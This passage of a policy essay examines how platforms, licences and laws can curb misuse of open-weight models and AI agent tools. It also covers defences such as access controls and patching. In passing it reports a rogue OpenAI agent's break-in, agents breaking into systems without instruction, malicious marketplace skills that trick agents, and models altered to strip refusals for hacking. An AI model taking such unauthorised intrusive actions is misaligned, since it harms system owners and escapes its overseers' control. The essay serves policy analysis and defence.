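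GitHub has no reason to act under this rule when an attacker downloads a tool once and runs it from their own server. The FortiGate attacker had CyberStrikeAI on such a server, and the project is still on GitHub. Trendshift's *AIPentest/CyberStrikeAI* shows developers still adding code in mid-November 2026, when the project had about 8,700 stars and 2,000 forks. Trendshift also lists HexStrike AI with about 13,600 stars and 3,000 forks, more than double the 6,161 stars and 1,390 forks that Ecosyste.ms' *0x4m4/hexstrike-ai* recorded in January.

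Kali Linux, an operating system for security testers, also added HexStrike to its official tools in release 2025.4, after Check Point had reported that criminals were interested in it. Kali's maintainers evidently think honest testers will use HexStrike, which makes it harder to argue that GitHub should remove it.

The malware rule doesn't fit propaganda or surveillance tools. GitHub defines technical harm as physical damage, downtime, lost data and the like, and a program that runs fake commenters causes none of these. In *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024), GitHub proposed treating deepfake software much as it treats security research, by banning actively harmful projects and allowing dual-use ones. It is often hard to tell which kind a project is. In *Monet*, a study of image models made for harmful purposes, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) found two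 GitHub projects that automate social media influencers, from inventing a persona to producing its posts. Both are meant for commercial account farming, but a political campaign could use the same functions.

Package registries deliver software ready to install, and their rules can be stricter. GitHub also sets the rules for npm, a large registry, and regards it as a place for installing and running code rather than for research, so it presumably gives less weight to a research purpose there. But users can install a tool straight from its repository, so a registry's refusal is only a small inconvenience.

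### Model hubs

ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* preserves the wording of Hugging Face's content policy from May 2026. The policy prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. It is hard to apply mainly because of the word "designed". A model altered to stop refusing requests will help an intruder, but also a defender who needs to study an attack.

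Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" in July. In early October, it removed an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Another altered version by the same uploader, whose name didn't mention hacking, stayed up. Models from other uploaders that openly advertise hacking also stayed up, including one whose creators claim to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed only that one model. If it removed the model because of its name, uploaders can comply with the policy by choosing a blander name.

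The altered GLM-5.3 that stayed up has an *access gate*, so users must accept conditions before downloading the files. A cautious developer can use a gate to record who downloads a model or to refuse some people. A gate does little to limit access when the uploader wants the model to spread, and anyone who downloads the model can upload an ungated copy.

Hugging Face also relies heavily on users to report bad models. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, each report of a repository opens a public discussion, which helps transparency but also warns the uploader. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 200 deepfake models on the site in December 2024 and judged that the company may act only after complaints. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* later found dozens of models whose file names openly described pornographic images of female celebrities.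 These should have been easy to find, because the policy clearly bans them and anyone can search for the names. A model trained to write propaganda would be much harder to spot if it had an innocent name and no description.

### OpenClaw's skill marketplace

Since February 2026, OpenClaw has used VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to check every skill submitted to its marketplace, ClawHub. ClawHub first computes a fingerprint of the skill's files and looks for it in VirusTotal's records. If there is no earlier analysis, an AI model examines the skill's instructions and scripts to work out what they do. ClawHub automatically approves skills that look harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones but leaves them available, and blocks malicious ones. It rescans all active skills daily in case a harmless one has changed.

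VPNCentral's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills* reports that Koi Security reviewed all 2,857 skills on ClawHub on 1 February and found 341 (12%) to be malicious. Koi linked 335 of these to a single campaign. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* describes one account that had published more than 300 skills under names such as "Yahoo Finance", all of them carrying malware. Snyk scanned 3,984 skills and found 283 with critical flaws that exposed passwords or keys, according to TechInformed's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning for ClawHub skills*. Snyk counted skills with dangerous flaws, so its figure shouldn't be added to Koi's count of malicious skills.

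These counts date from about the time scanning started, so they don't show how well it works. OpenClaw warns that scanning will miss some attacks, especially skills that use ordinary language to get an agent to do harm. But if one campaign was behind nearly all the malicious skills, even an imperfect scan could have removed most of them once somebody recognised the pattern.

The scan mostly protects people who install skills. It looks for code that steals data, downloads hidden programs or tricks the agent. A skill that runs a hundred fake commenters as advertised does none of this to the person who installed it. A skill for breaking into networks might get a warning because its code resembles malware, but users could still download it.

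The same AI model could probably also look for skills with a harmful purpose. This would add little work, because the model already examines every submission. It might stop the most obvious cases, but dual-use tools would pose the same problem as they do for GitHub, and an operator who couldn't find a skill could ask a model to write one.

### Model hosts and cloud companies

If an agent calls a hosted model, the provider can still refuse requests or close the account, as OpenAI did with one of the attackers who used Hermes Agent. Some companies that host other developers' models are less strict. Wang and colleagues found that Runware, which sells access to image models, offered 3,928 entries matching models they had classed as harmful. Their broad definition covers anything that at least one of seven model hubs prohibits or restricts, and most of the models they found make sexual images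 or copy protected characters. Still, a model that breaks one hub's rules can be sold as a convenient service elsewhere.

A cloud company usually doesn't know what customers run on the machines it rents out. It can close an account after someone reports an attack from one of its addresses. Some people want it to act earlier by verifying customers' identities before renting them powerful hardware, as a bank does before opening an account. Casper and colleagues include such "know your customer" checks in a list of nontechnical measures for open-weight models, but leave it to others to assess them.

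Customer checks would matter most for agents that need hardware few people own. Many people who want to run GLM-5.3, for example, would have to rent a machine. The small models that CopyCop is thought to use can run at home, where no cloud company can refuse service. The largest cloud companies also accounted for only about a third of the exposed Ollama servers.

Deciding which customers to check is hard. If a cloud company checked only those who rent enough computing power to train a leading model, it would inconvenience very few people, but it would miss attackers who rent the much smaller amount needed to run an agent. Checking everyone who rents a single large server as well would catch more attackers, but it would also inconvenience a great many students and small firms.

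An identity check can't show what a customer intends to do. It is mainly useful after an attack, when investigators have traced it to a rented machine and want a name. That name may be wrong, because criminals can use stolen documents or a front company. The operators whom Symantec caught were looking for other people's AI services to hijack, and in a case like that the check would identify the victim.

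Large cloud companies already have a reason to check some customers, because they lose money to people who pay with stolen cards. But a small host may attract business because it asks few questions. If checks are voluntary, the customers who most need checking will tend to move to hosts that don't check, so a government would probably have to require checks for them to be effective.

### Identifiers for agents

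An agent eventually has to contact someone, and the chat services and websites it uses to do so can refuse it service. One of the Hermes Agent attackers gave orders through Telegram, which could have closed the account if it had known how the account was being used. But chat services and websites often can't tell that they are dealing with an agent, let alone who runs it.

An *agent identifier* would help with this. The operator would register with an issuer, perhaps a company or a public body, and receive a secret digital key. The agent would sign each request to a website with the key. The website would check the signature against a public list and decide whether to let the agent in. If the agent misbehaved, the website could complain to the issuer, which could contact the operator or cancel the registration. The issuer could keep the operator's name private and show websites only a number.

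*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists standards for agent identity among the missing infrastructure. The paper was written for the Australian government and covers organisations whose agents interact with those of other organisations. A single body can control every agent inside one company, and a group of companies can agree on shared rules. The open internet has no central authority, so an organisation has to rely on public infrastructure to know what it is dealing with. However, the paper leaves aside cases in which a person breaks the agreed rules, which include most deliberate misuse.

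Companies whose agents do honest business are the most likely to adopt identifiers voluntarily. A travel company wants airlines' websites to admit its booking agent, and an airline is more willing to admit an agent if it knows whom to call when something goes wrong. Some hobbyists might register too, if it were free and quick. Someone who runs fake accounts has no reason to register, and anyone operating a self-hosted framework can have it send unsigned requests.

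Websites could refuse unidentified agents, but they would first have to recognise them. A missing signature doesn't prove that a visitor is an agent, because people's browsers don't send one either. Suppose a site gets a million visits a day, 900,000 from people and 100,000 from unidentified agents, and 1,000 of the agent visits are harmful. If its detector flags 80% of agent visits and 2% of visits from people, the site would block 800 visits from harmful agents, 79,200 from harmless agents and 18,000 from people. These invented numbers probably overstate how many harmful agents the site would catch, since their operators have the most reason to make them look human.

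Most operators of the harmless agents could solve their problem by registering. The 18,000 people would have to prove that they are people, and to be sure, a site would have to demand proof from everyone. That might greatly reduce fake accounts, but it would also end anonymous use of the site, which would be a serious loss for a dissident. It would also make the issuers powerful, because an issuer that cancelled someone's registration could shut that person's agent out of much of the web.

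Identifiers would probably help social networks the most, because these platforms already require accounts and can attach conditions to them. Identifiers would do much less against break-ins. The owners of the hacked FortiGate firewalls hadn't set strong passwords, so they would be unlikely to set up signature checks.

### What takedowns achieve

The best evidence on takedowns comes from image models. In May 2025 Civitai, a large hub for such models, announced a ban on those made to depict real people. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, payment processors had pressured the site. Civitai users copied more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face. The models broke Hugging Face's rules too, but *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) cites reporting that some stayed up for nearly five months despite several requests to remove them.

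In a larger study, Wang and colleagues searched eight hubs with 99 keywords taken from the hubs' own rules, used an AI model to classify the results, and found 23,947 harmful models. About 41% were copies from another hub. Most of the copies were on CivArchive, a site that indexes models from other hubs and publishes no content policy. Of the 8,318 harmful models listed there, 997 had disappeared from Civitai but were still available to anyone.

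That is 12% of the harmful models in the archive, not 12% of the models Civitai removed. Wang and colleagues counted the removed models that had survived, but there is no matching count of those that had vanished, so Civitai's takedowns may have worked quite well or hardly at all. The study also measured whether models were available but doesn't show how many people still downloaded them after the takedown.

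Casper and colleagues expect a model to become much less accessible when companies stop serving it, even though existing copies remain. The same seems likely for agent tools. When GitHub removes a project, it is no longer where most people would look first, and the remaining copies come from strangers and are riskier to install. Criminals readily disguise malware as something useful, as they did with the 12% of skills on ClawHub that were malicious, and people who want hacking tools are attractive targets.

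Takedowns therefore probably deter people who look for a tool on impulse and give up if they can't find it within an hour. They may include some stalkers and some teenagers who want to try hacking. The Taiwan attackers and the operators of CopyCop can keep their own copies, so takedowns won't deter them.

Hubs could make takedowns more effective. CivArchive keeps many of its spare copies on Hugging Face, where Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 files to 424 accounts. Hugging Face could cut off those copies by acting against a few hundred users. It can't rely on reports to find them, because 80% of the repositories involved have missing or empty descriptions. But it already compares the fingerprints of uploaded files with VirusTotal's list of known malware, and could use the same method to find exact copies of models that it or another hub has removed. An uploader could defeat this by changing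 the file slightly, though many people who copy thousands of files at once might not bother.

Advance notice makes takedowns less effective. Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it removed their models, which was fair to them, but people began copying the models faster as soon as it announced this. Even a rumour of removal may speed up copying. On 10 October 2026 a post on X recommended several hacking agents and urged readers to fork them before they vanished. CyberStrikeAI gained 105 forks that day, its highest daily total in two months, although daily forks had begun to rise two days earlier.

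### When platforms refuse the wrong people

GitHub's tolerant policy grew out of a removal that many researchers thought was wrong. In 2021 it took down code that demonstrated an attack on Microsoft Exchange, a widely used mail server. Microsoft owns GitHub, and critics complained that similar code aimed at other companies' products had stayed up, though SecurityWeek notes that GitHub had removed some such code too. GitHub then proposed a ban on exploits that support ongoing attacks. After researchers objected, it adopted a revised rule that explicitly permits dual-use work (*Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research*, 2021).

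The researchers had a good point, because defenders need attack code during an attack to check whether their own systems are vulnerable and to write programs that detect the intruders. If GitHub removes the code then, it hinders some attackers but also the people trying to stop them. The current rule handles this fairly well, since requiring a login slows automatic downloads but still lets researchers get the code.

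Altered models present the same problem. A hub that removed every model without refusals would also remove some that investigators could use to investigate a break-in. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) explains that after the rogue OpenAI agent's break-in, Hugging Face staff tried leading hosted models before turning to GLM-5.2, but the hosted models didn't work. The investigation involved submitting large amounts of real attack data, which a provider's filters can easily mistake for an attack.

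The people affected often have little say, although GitHub has an appeals process and ClawHub's maintainers invite publishers to write to them about skills the scan has wrongly flagged. According to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face reserves the right to restrict content outside its listed categories, case by case, without defining the criteria or promising notice. Some discretion is reasonable, since nobody can list every dangerous model in advance, but an uploader can't argue that a decision broke the rules if the criteria are undefined. Hugging Face's silence about the altered GLM-5.3 models also suggests that it doesn't always explain its decisions. Those decisions matter more now that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, is buying the company.

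Payment processors are even harder to challenge. Their pressure on Civitai probably did some good for the people whose likenesses the models copied. But processors could put the same pressure on a site that hosts security tools or models for dissidents, and the site's users could complain only to the site, which would not have made the decision.

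## What can licences and law require?

Licences and laws can influence what companies publish and help punish attackers whom the police identify, but they do little to stop an anonymous operator from running a downloaded agent. Most open-source licences allow any use. Laws against hacking tools depend on intent, which protects most makers of agent tools. The newer AI laws mostly bind large model developers and have the most effect before release.

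### Licences that restrict use

Copyright law forbids copying software without the owner's permission, and a licence grants that permission with conditions. OpenClaw uses the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software if they keep the copyright notice. Someone who uses OpenClaw to attack a water utility commits a crime but doesn't breach the licence.

Open-source licences permit any use by design. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the Open Source Definition, refuses to approve any licence that discriminates against people, groups or "fields of endeavor". Its examples of forbidden restrictions are bans on business use and on genetic research. One practical reason is that a modern program may contain hundreds of components. If each had its own list of banned uses, users would have to check every list, and some would conflict. Bans also tend to be vague. For example,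 the programmer Douglas Crockford once released code on condition that people use it "for Good, not Evil". By his account, IBM's lawyers asked for an exemption, and he granted it.

Some AI developers use restrictive licences anyway. Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), which became popular in 2022 with the language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion, list forbidden uses and require anyone who passes the model on to impose the same list. Meta's terms for Llama forbid creating malware, promoting disinformation and collecting private information about people without the right to do so. CopyCop probably used an altered Llama, which would have broken these terms.

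Normally only the licensor can sue over such a breach. The target of a smear campaign, for example, usually cannot, because they are not a party to Meta's licence. A licensor can claim copyright infringement or breach of contract, but both claims have weaknesses when the product is a model. An American appeals court confirmed in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) that a copyright owner can enforce the conditions of an open-source licence. But it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights at all, because a training process sets their values, not a human author. A contract binds only people who agreed to it, and someone who got the model from a third party can argue that they never did. In a volunteer project, each contributor usually owns the part they wrote and could sue over it, but probably none can afford to.

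There seems to be no public case of a court enforcing a use ban in a model or software licence against a malicious user. The best-known breach became public in November 2024, when Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on Llama. Meta called any such use unauthorised but had no practical way to stop it and apparently did not sue. The following month, Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen account keys to make abusive images with its hosted AI service. A court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on, and the company later named four suspects in four countries. That case rested on unauthorised access to Microsoft's servers, but when users host a model themselves, its developer has no server to protect and no logs to search.

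A use ban still has some effect on companies with lawyers, and it gives a hosting platform a reason beyond its own terms to remove a project. But even an attacker who worried about licences could easily avoid restrictive ones. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, and OpenAI released gpt-oss under the similarly permissive Apache licence, with a short policy that asks users only to obey the law. Adding a use ban to an existing tool also affects only later versions, because earlier copies keep the old licence.

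### Laws on attack tools

The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, usually called the Budapest Convention, has more than 80 member countries. Its Article 6 requires them to punish people who make, sell, obtain for use, distribute or possess certain hacking tools. Three conditions limit the offence:

1. The tool is "designed or adapted primarily" for illegal access, illegal interception, or interference with data or systems.
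2. The person acts intentionally and without right.
3. The person intends that someone will use the tool for one of those crimes.

The article creates no liability where the purpose is lawful, "such as for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system". The drafters considered but rejected covering every tool that could be used to commit a crime. Countries may opt out of much of the article, and the United States has done so for tools that damage data or disrupt systems.

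Britain's version, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, is broader. It covers any "article", including any program, whatever its design. It is an offence to make or supply one intending it to be used for a computer crime, to obtain one for that purpose, or to supply one while "believing that it is likely" to be used that way. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Section 3A has no explicit exception for authorised testing, so testers rely on their lack of criminal intent and on prosecutors' judgement. Under their guidance, prosecutors should consider whether the maker developed the tool primarily for crime and whether many people use it legitimately.

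| What the person does | Article 6 | Section 3A |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a general framework such as OpenClaw | No offence, since crime is not its main purpose | No offence without criminal intent or a belief that criminal use is likely |
| Publishes an agent for authorised security testing, such as HexStrike AI | No offence if the purpose is genuine | Probably no offence, but knowledge of criminal use increases the risk |
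| Sells an attack agent to criminals | Offence | Offence |
| Downloads a general framework in order to break into a network | Offence only if the person adapts it mainly for that purpose | Offence |

The second row is the hardest to apply. After Check Point reported that criminals were discussing HexStrike, its developer could no longer say that misuse was unimaginable. Somebody will almost certainly misuse a tool with thousands of downloads, but that doesn't make criminal use of any given copy likely. The Act doesn't specify which of these counts. HexStrike's inclusion in Kali Linux would help its developer as evidence of wide legitimate use. The written warnings in tools such as Strix hardly hinder attackers, but they would also be useful in court as evidence of what the maintainers intended.

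Prosecutors have mostly used section 3A against people who knowingly dealt with criminals. Adam Mudd, for example, wrote a program for knocking websites offline and rented it to customers, who used it in about 1.7 million attacks. A court sentenced him to two years' detention in 2017. Someone who publishes a free testing agent and never deals with its users would be much harder to convict.

After Germany banned hacking tools in 2007, some researchers doubted that the law would protect them and took their programs offline or moved them abroad. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court explained that the ban covers a program only if its maker had a criminal purpose, and that being suitable for crime is not enough. This settled most of the worry, but the ban had already burdened honest developers for two years.

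These laws also have gaps. China and Russia are not parties to the Budapest Convention, although Article 285 of China's Criminal Law punishes people who supply tools made specially for intrusion, or who knowingly supply any tool to an intruder. Article 6 of the convention and section 3A cover only computer crimes, so they don't prohibit supplying a framework for running fake commenters or an agent that identifies people from their public posts, although privacy, harassment or election laws may apply to whoever uses these tools.

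### Open source in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems built on those models, and *deployers*, who use a system under their own authority. Its treatment of open source differs for each group.

Under Article 2(12), the EU AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are put on the market or into service as high-risk systems (for uses such as hiring and policing), fall under the Article 5 bans on practices such as harmful manipulation, or fall under the Article 50 transparency rules. Many agents lose the exemption because the transparency rules cover systems that talk to people or generate text and images. But if an agent isn't high-risk, the Act then requires little more than disclosure.

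Article 25(4) requires a company that provides a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each supplier of tools or components about the information and help the company needs to comply. People who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they are publishing general-purpose models. A volunteer who maintains a memory module therefore owes nothing under this rule to a hospital that builds the module into a diagnostic agent.

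Article 53(2) of the EU's AI Act exempts some open-source developers from preparing the technical documents that other developers owe to regulators and to companies building on their models. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and basic information about it, under a licence that allows free access, use, modification and distribution. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines interpret "open-source" fairly strictly, though they allow some terms aimed at safety. Llama's licence, which requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, doesn't qualify.

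The Act has no separate category for agents. *Regulating AI Agents* cites the Commission's view that an agent contains at least a general-purpose model and usually some interface, which together make an AI system. An agent framework published without a model is closer to a component, and a user creates the system by connecting the two. The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a system and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. Putting a system into service includes using it oneself, so a firm that connects OpenClaw to an open-weight model for its own staff can be both provider and deployer.

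Someone who gives an existing system a new purpose also becomes its provider if the change makes the system high-risk. Under an amendment adopted in June 2026, the original provider must then supply documentation, a description of known failures and some technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. A maintainer may need only a sentence in the instructions to avoid this duty. However, according to *Regulating AI Agents*, under the Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026 a provider cannot escape the high-risk category just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms if its other materials show that those uses are feasible and foreseeable.

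The high-risk list includes systems for monitoring workers and systems intended to influence how people vote. An employer who assembles an agent to inform on staff would become the provider of a high-risk system, with duties to manage its risks and document its design. In principle, someone who builds a network of fake voters would have the same duties. A regulator can fine the employer, which has an address and assets, but the propagandist will simply ignore these duties. The duties also don't start until December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others.

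*Regulating AI Agents* finds that the Act's demanding rules against misuse fall almost entirely on providers of models with systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice spells out these rules. Providers must always assess four risks, including offensive hacking and harmful manipulation, and must test the model with tools, as part of a larger system. If the risk is unacceptable, they must restrict or withhold the model. The paper considers access limits and staged release fairly promising, but notes that these measures give no control over the agents people build once they have the model.

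The rules further down the chain protect the system more than its potential victims. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist "unauthorised third parties" who try to manipulate them, but this doesn't help when the attacker is the authorised operator. Deployers mainly have to follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep logs. The Act's important provision for misuse of self-hosted agents is therefore the end of the exemption in Article 53(2). It applies to foreign developers who offer their models in the EU, and it takes effect before release, when a developer can still decide to withhold the weights.

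### Bills in the United States

As of early December 2026, Congress was considering three major bills on advanced AI, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block releases that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards, but it would also let the government block dangerous models.

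The power to block a release suits open-weight models because regulators can do little after publication. The SAFE AI Act would also give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, while most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. An emergency order could shut down a hosted model, but not downloaded copies of an open-weight one. The bill would leave states free to set stricter rules, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

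The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised, would cover open releases. Its definitions contain no exemption for open weights, and "deploy" includes making a model available to others for modification or copying, which describes publishing the weights. The bill also gives releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change in deployment that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. So a company that offered a model through its own servers in March and wanted to publish the weights in June could not rely on the March assessment.

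That text offers a useful answer to the problem of small additions, in which each developer defends a release by pointing to the previous one. It excludes information from catastrophic risk only if people can already find it in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model). A developer could not claim this exclusion because a rival's open-weight model already gave the same answers.

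The bill would not affect most open-source developers. It covers a model only if its training took more than 10^26 calculations. The main duties fall on developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The makers of CyberStrikeAI or Hermes Agent would have no duties under the bill for publishing a framework, and a campaign like the one against FortiGate firewalls would probably cause too little damage to count as catastrophic.

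California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish and follow a safety policy, and to release a model card (a document describing the model) for each frontier model they deploy. These rules apply whether or not the developer releases its models openly, according to *SB 53 FAQs*.

American law has less influence over foreign developers. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and Congress cannot make Moonshot get approval before publishing a model in China, but it could order American model hubs and cloud companies not to distribute it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips and large data centres are more plausible chokepoints than a model that people have already copied.

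### China's guidance

TC260, the committee that writes China's national cybersecurity standards, gives advice on open-source models. According to a summary by Tse and colleagues, it recommends that developers and open-source communities work more closely together to strengthen rules on disclosing risks, define prohibited uses clearly and set out who has which security obligations.

The guidance from TC260, a Chinese standards committee, carries no penalty of its own. Its request for clearly defined prohibited uses points towards licences like RAIL and Llama's, which are also hard to enforce. The guidance may matter more than it would elsewhere, because Chinese regulators often turn technical standards into working requirements, and large companies have good reason to follow the advice before it becomes compulsory. China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, apply to services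 offered to the public in mainland China. They largely exclude companies that only publish weights and people who run models privately. TC260's guidance therefore fills a gap, at least for developers who want to stay on good terms with the state.

### Should developers pay for misuse?

Liability would let victims claim compensation from whoever made the model or tool. The best argument for it is that the developer is often the only party victims can find and sue. The hackers who stole Taiwanese personnel records will not pay anyone, and many victims never learn who attacked them. A developer that expects to pay for foreseeable harm also has a reason to test the worst case before release, even if no regulator has the staff to check. Companies that earn billions from AI can buy insurance, and an insurer would question them about a model with no working refusals.

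California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers liable when their models caused or "materially enabled" critical harms (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. This alarmed open-source developers, who cannot shut down copies that other people run. Legislators later limited the requirement to copies under the developer's control. In *Supporting Openness & Safety*, Slater (2026) describes a wider pattern of bills that assume one company makes a product, distributes it and governs its later use. He writes that in more recent Californian debates, open-source developers won changes that preserved openness without giving up the safety goals.

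Causation is a serious difficulty in holding a developer liable, because a criminal deliberately chose to misuse the tool and courts are often reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's crime. Others may have contributed to the harm too. After the Taiwan attack, a court would find it very hard to divide responsibility for the damage among the developers of the two open-source frameworks, the operator, the model's developer and the agencies with weak passwords.

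Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would cover an agent that breaks into a company's systems without being instructed to. The rule seems to offer little to victims of deliberate misuse, because an attack that the operator ordered was intended, at least by the operator.

Liability would be hardest on volunteers. They earn nothing from their tools to pay for insurance, and even a successful defence in court can cost more than a year's wages. The MIT licence disclaims liability towards users, but the disclaimer doesn't bind a victim who never accepted the licence. Some maintainers would stop work and others would publish anonymously. Attackers could still use existing copies, while honest users would lose security fixes. Maintainers might also avoid learning how people misuse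 their tools, because that knowledge could count against them under a rule like section 3A.

Legislators can protect volunteers without exempting everyone. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A company that builds such software into something it sells takes on the liability. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds also separate large developers from hobbyists. Legislators could also create a *safe harbour*, which protects developers from claims if they meet set conditions. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes one for open weights, to help American developers compete now that Chinese labs are the default choice. A safe harbour that required worst-case testing before release would give a large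 developer a strong reason to do it, but one without conditions would remove the incentive that liability is supposed to create.

None of these rules would directly deter an attacker abroad. In December 2024 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on a Moscow organisation tied to CopyCop, but the network kept adding sites the following year. Liability for American developers might not reduce what such attackers can download, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and would still be available if every American company stopped publishing weights.

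## Which defences work whoever runs the agent?

The owner of a target can protect it without knowing which model an attacker uses or what country the attacker is in. An intruder has to log in to a water utility's equipment or exploit a flaw in it. The utility controls that equipment, so the intruder can't delete its login check as they could a check in their own copy of a tool. Similarly, a social network decides which accounts to keep, and a company decides how much personal data to store. These defences can fail, and attackers with better models will get past more of them, but they apply to every attacker, including those who use no AI.

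### Breaking the steps of an intrusion

The attacker who broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls got little further where victims had taken basic precautions. Each step of the attack depended on the one before, so blocking one step could often prevent the later ones.

The attacker first had to reach a firewall's management page over the internet. If the owner blocks outside access to that page, or allows it only from a few known addresses, the attacker can't try passwords there. Multi-factor login protects against a guessed password by also requiring a second proof, such as a code from an app. AWS recommends it for ordinary remote users as well as administrators, because the attacker also took users' passwords from the firewalls' settings. A fake login page can still trick someone into handing over both the password and the code.

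Once inside a network, the attacker looked for programs with known flaws. Patching (installing the software maker's fix) removes those flaws. The attacker also targeted backup servers, which often hold passwords that give broad access. AWS advises isolating these servers from the rest of the network and keeping backup copies that even an administrator can't alter. A victim with such copies can rebuild its systems without paying a ransom, though the copies don't help if the attacker threatens to publish stolen data.

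Owners can also watch for intruders who get through. According to AWS, looking for particular hacking tools has limited value because professional testers use the same ones. Unusual behaviour, such as a login from an unexpected country, is a better sign, and it looks much the same whether an agent or a person is responsible.

The FortiGate victims' weaknesses are common. Palo Alto Networks reviewed 750 incidents and mostly blamed basic failings such as weak logins and badly configured systems, according to an article on longform.social.

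### The strain on patching

AI has made patching much harder to keep up with. By 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly catalogued software flaws that year (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Another count puts the total for all of 2025 at 48,150. VulnCheck says researchers found most of the new flaws with AI (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*). APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) partly attributes the increase to organisations clearing backlogs and to open-source projects getting sustained scrutiny for the first time.

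Attackers use very few of these flaws. VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4%, or 1,363 so far in 2026, and says it has stayed steady. The number of most urgent flaws, those exploited within 31 days of publication, may not have grown. The Next Web reports roughly 200, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. So an owner who knew which flaws mattered could ignore most of them.

In June, CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, issued a directive on how quickly federal agencies must fix software flaws. The deadline depends on whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers are known to be using the flaw, whether they could fully automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. In the worst case, the agency must fix the flaw within three days and check whether someone has already broken in. AI agents probably make more flaws urgent, because they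 can automate attacks that used to need a person. The directive doesn't bind anyone outside the federal government, but anyone can use its criteria to decide which flaws to fix first.

The second question depends on an up-to-date list of flaws that attackers are known to use. OpenEMR is a free medical-records program used by an estimated 100,000 medical providers. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that in November, attackers began exploiting five new flaws in the program within 24 hours of the flaws receiving catalogue numbers. VulnCheck saw this on decoy copies it had set up. In early December, CISA's list still had no OpenEMR flaws, so a clinic that waited for the official list would have acted too late. The delay is worrying, even though VulnCheck has its own list to promote and the attacks on its decoys came from only 12 addresses.

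Estimates of how quickly attackers move differ enormously:

| Source of the estimate | Earlier figure | 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, median | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half) |
| An adviser at Recorded Future, average | 72 hours (2025) | 24 hours |
| A news summary by ThreatCluster, average | 53 days (2024) | about 8 hours |

Carrier Management (2026) reports the second estimate, and the third comes from ThreatCluster's *AI Accelerates Vulnerability Exploitation* (2026). The three estimates can't all be measuring the same thing, but all are falling. ThreatCluster also cites Verizon's annual report on data breaches, in which organisations took a median of 43 days to fix flaws that attackers were known to be using. An owner who took 43 days would usually be in time by VulnCheck's estimate but far too late by the other two. The share of organisations that fully fixed such flaws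 fell from 38% to 26%.

### AI that finds flaws, and people who fix them

Anthropic's early-access programme for its restricted Mythos models is called Project Glasswing. Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and records the results in a public ledger. VulnCheck reviewed the ledger in November, and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the breakdown:

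| Status on 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Not yet listed in the public ledger | 30,617 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Listed, but not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Total | 37,966 |

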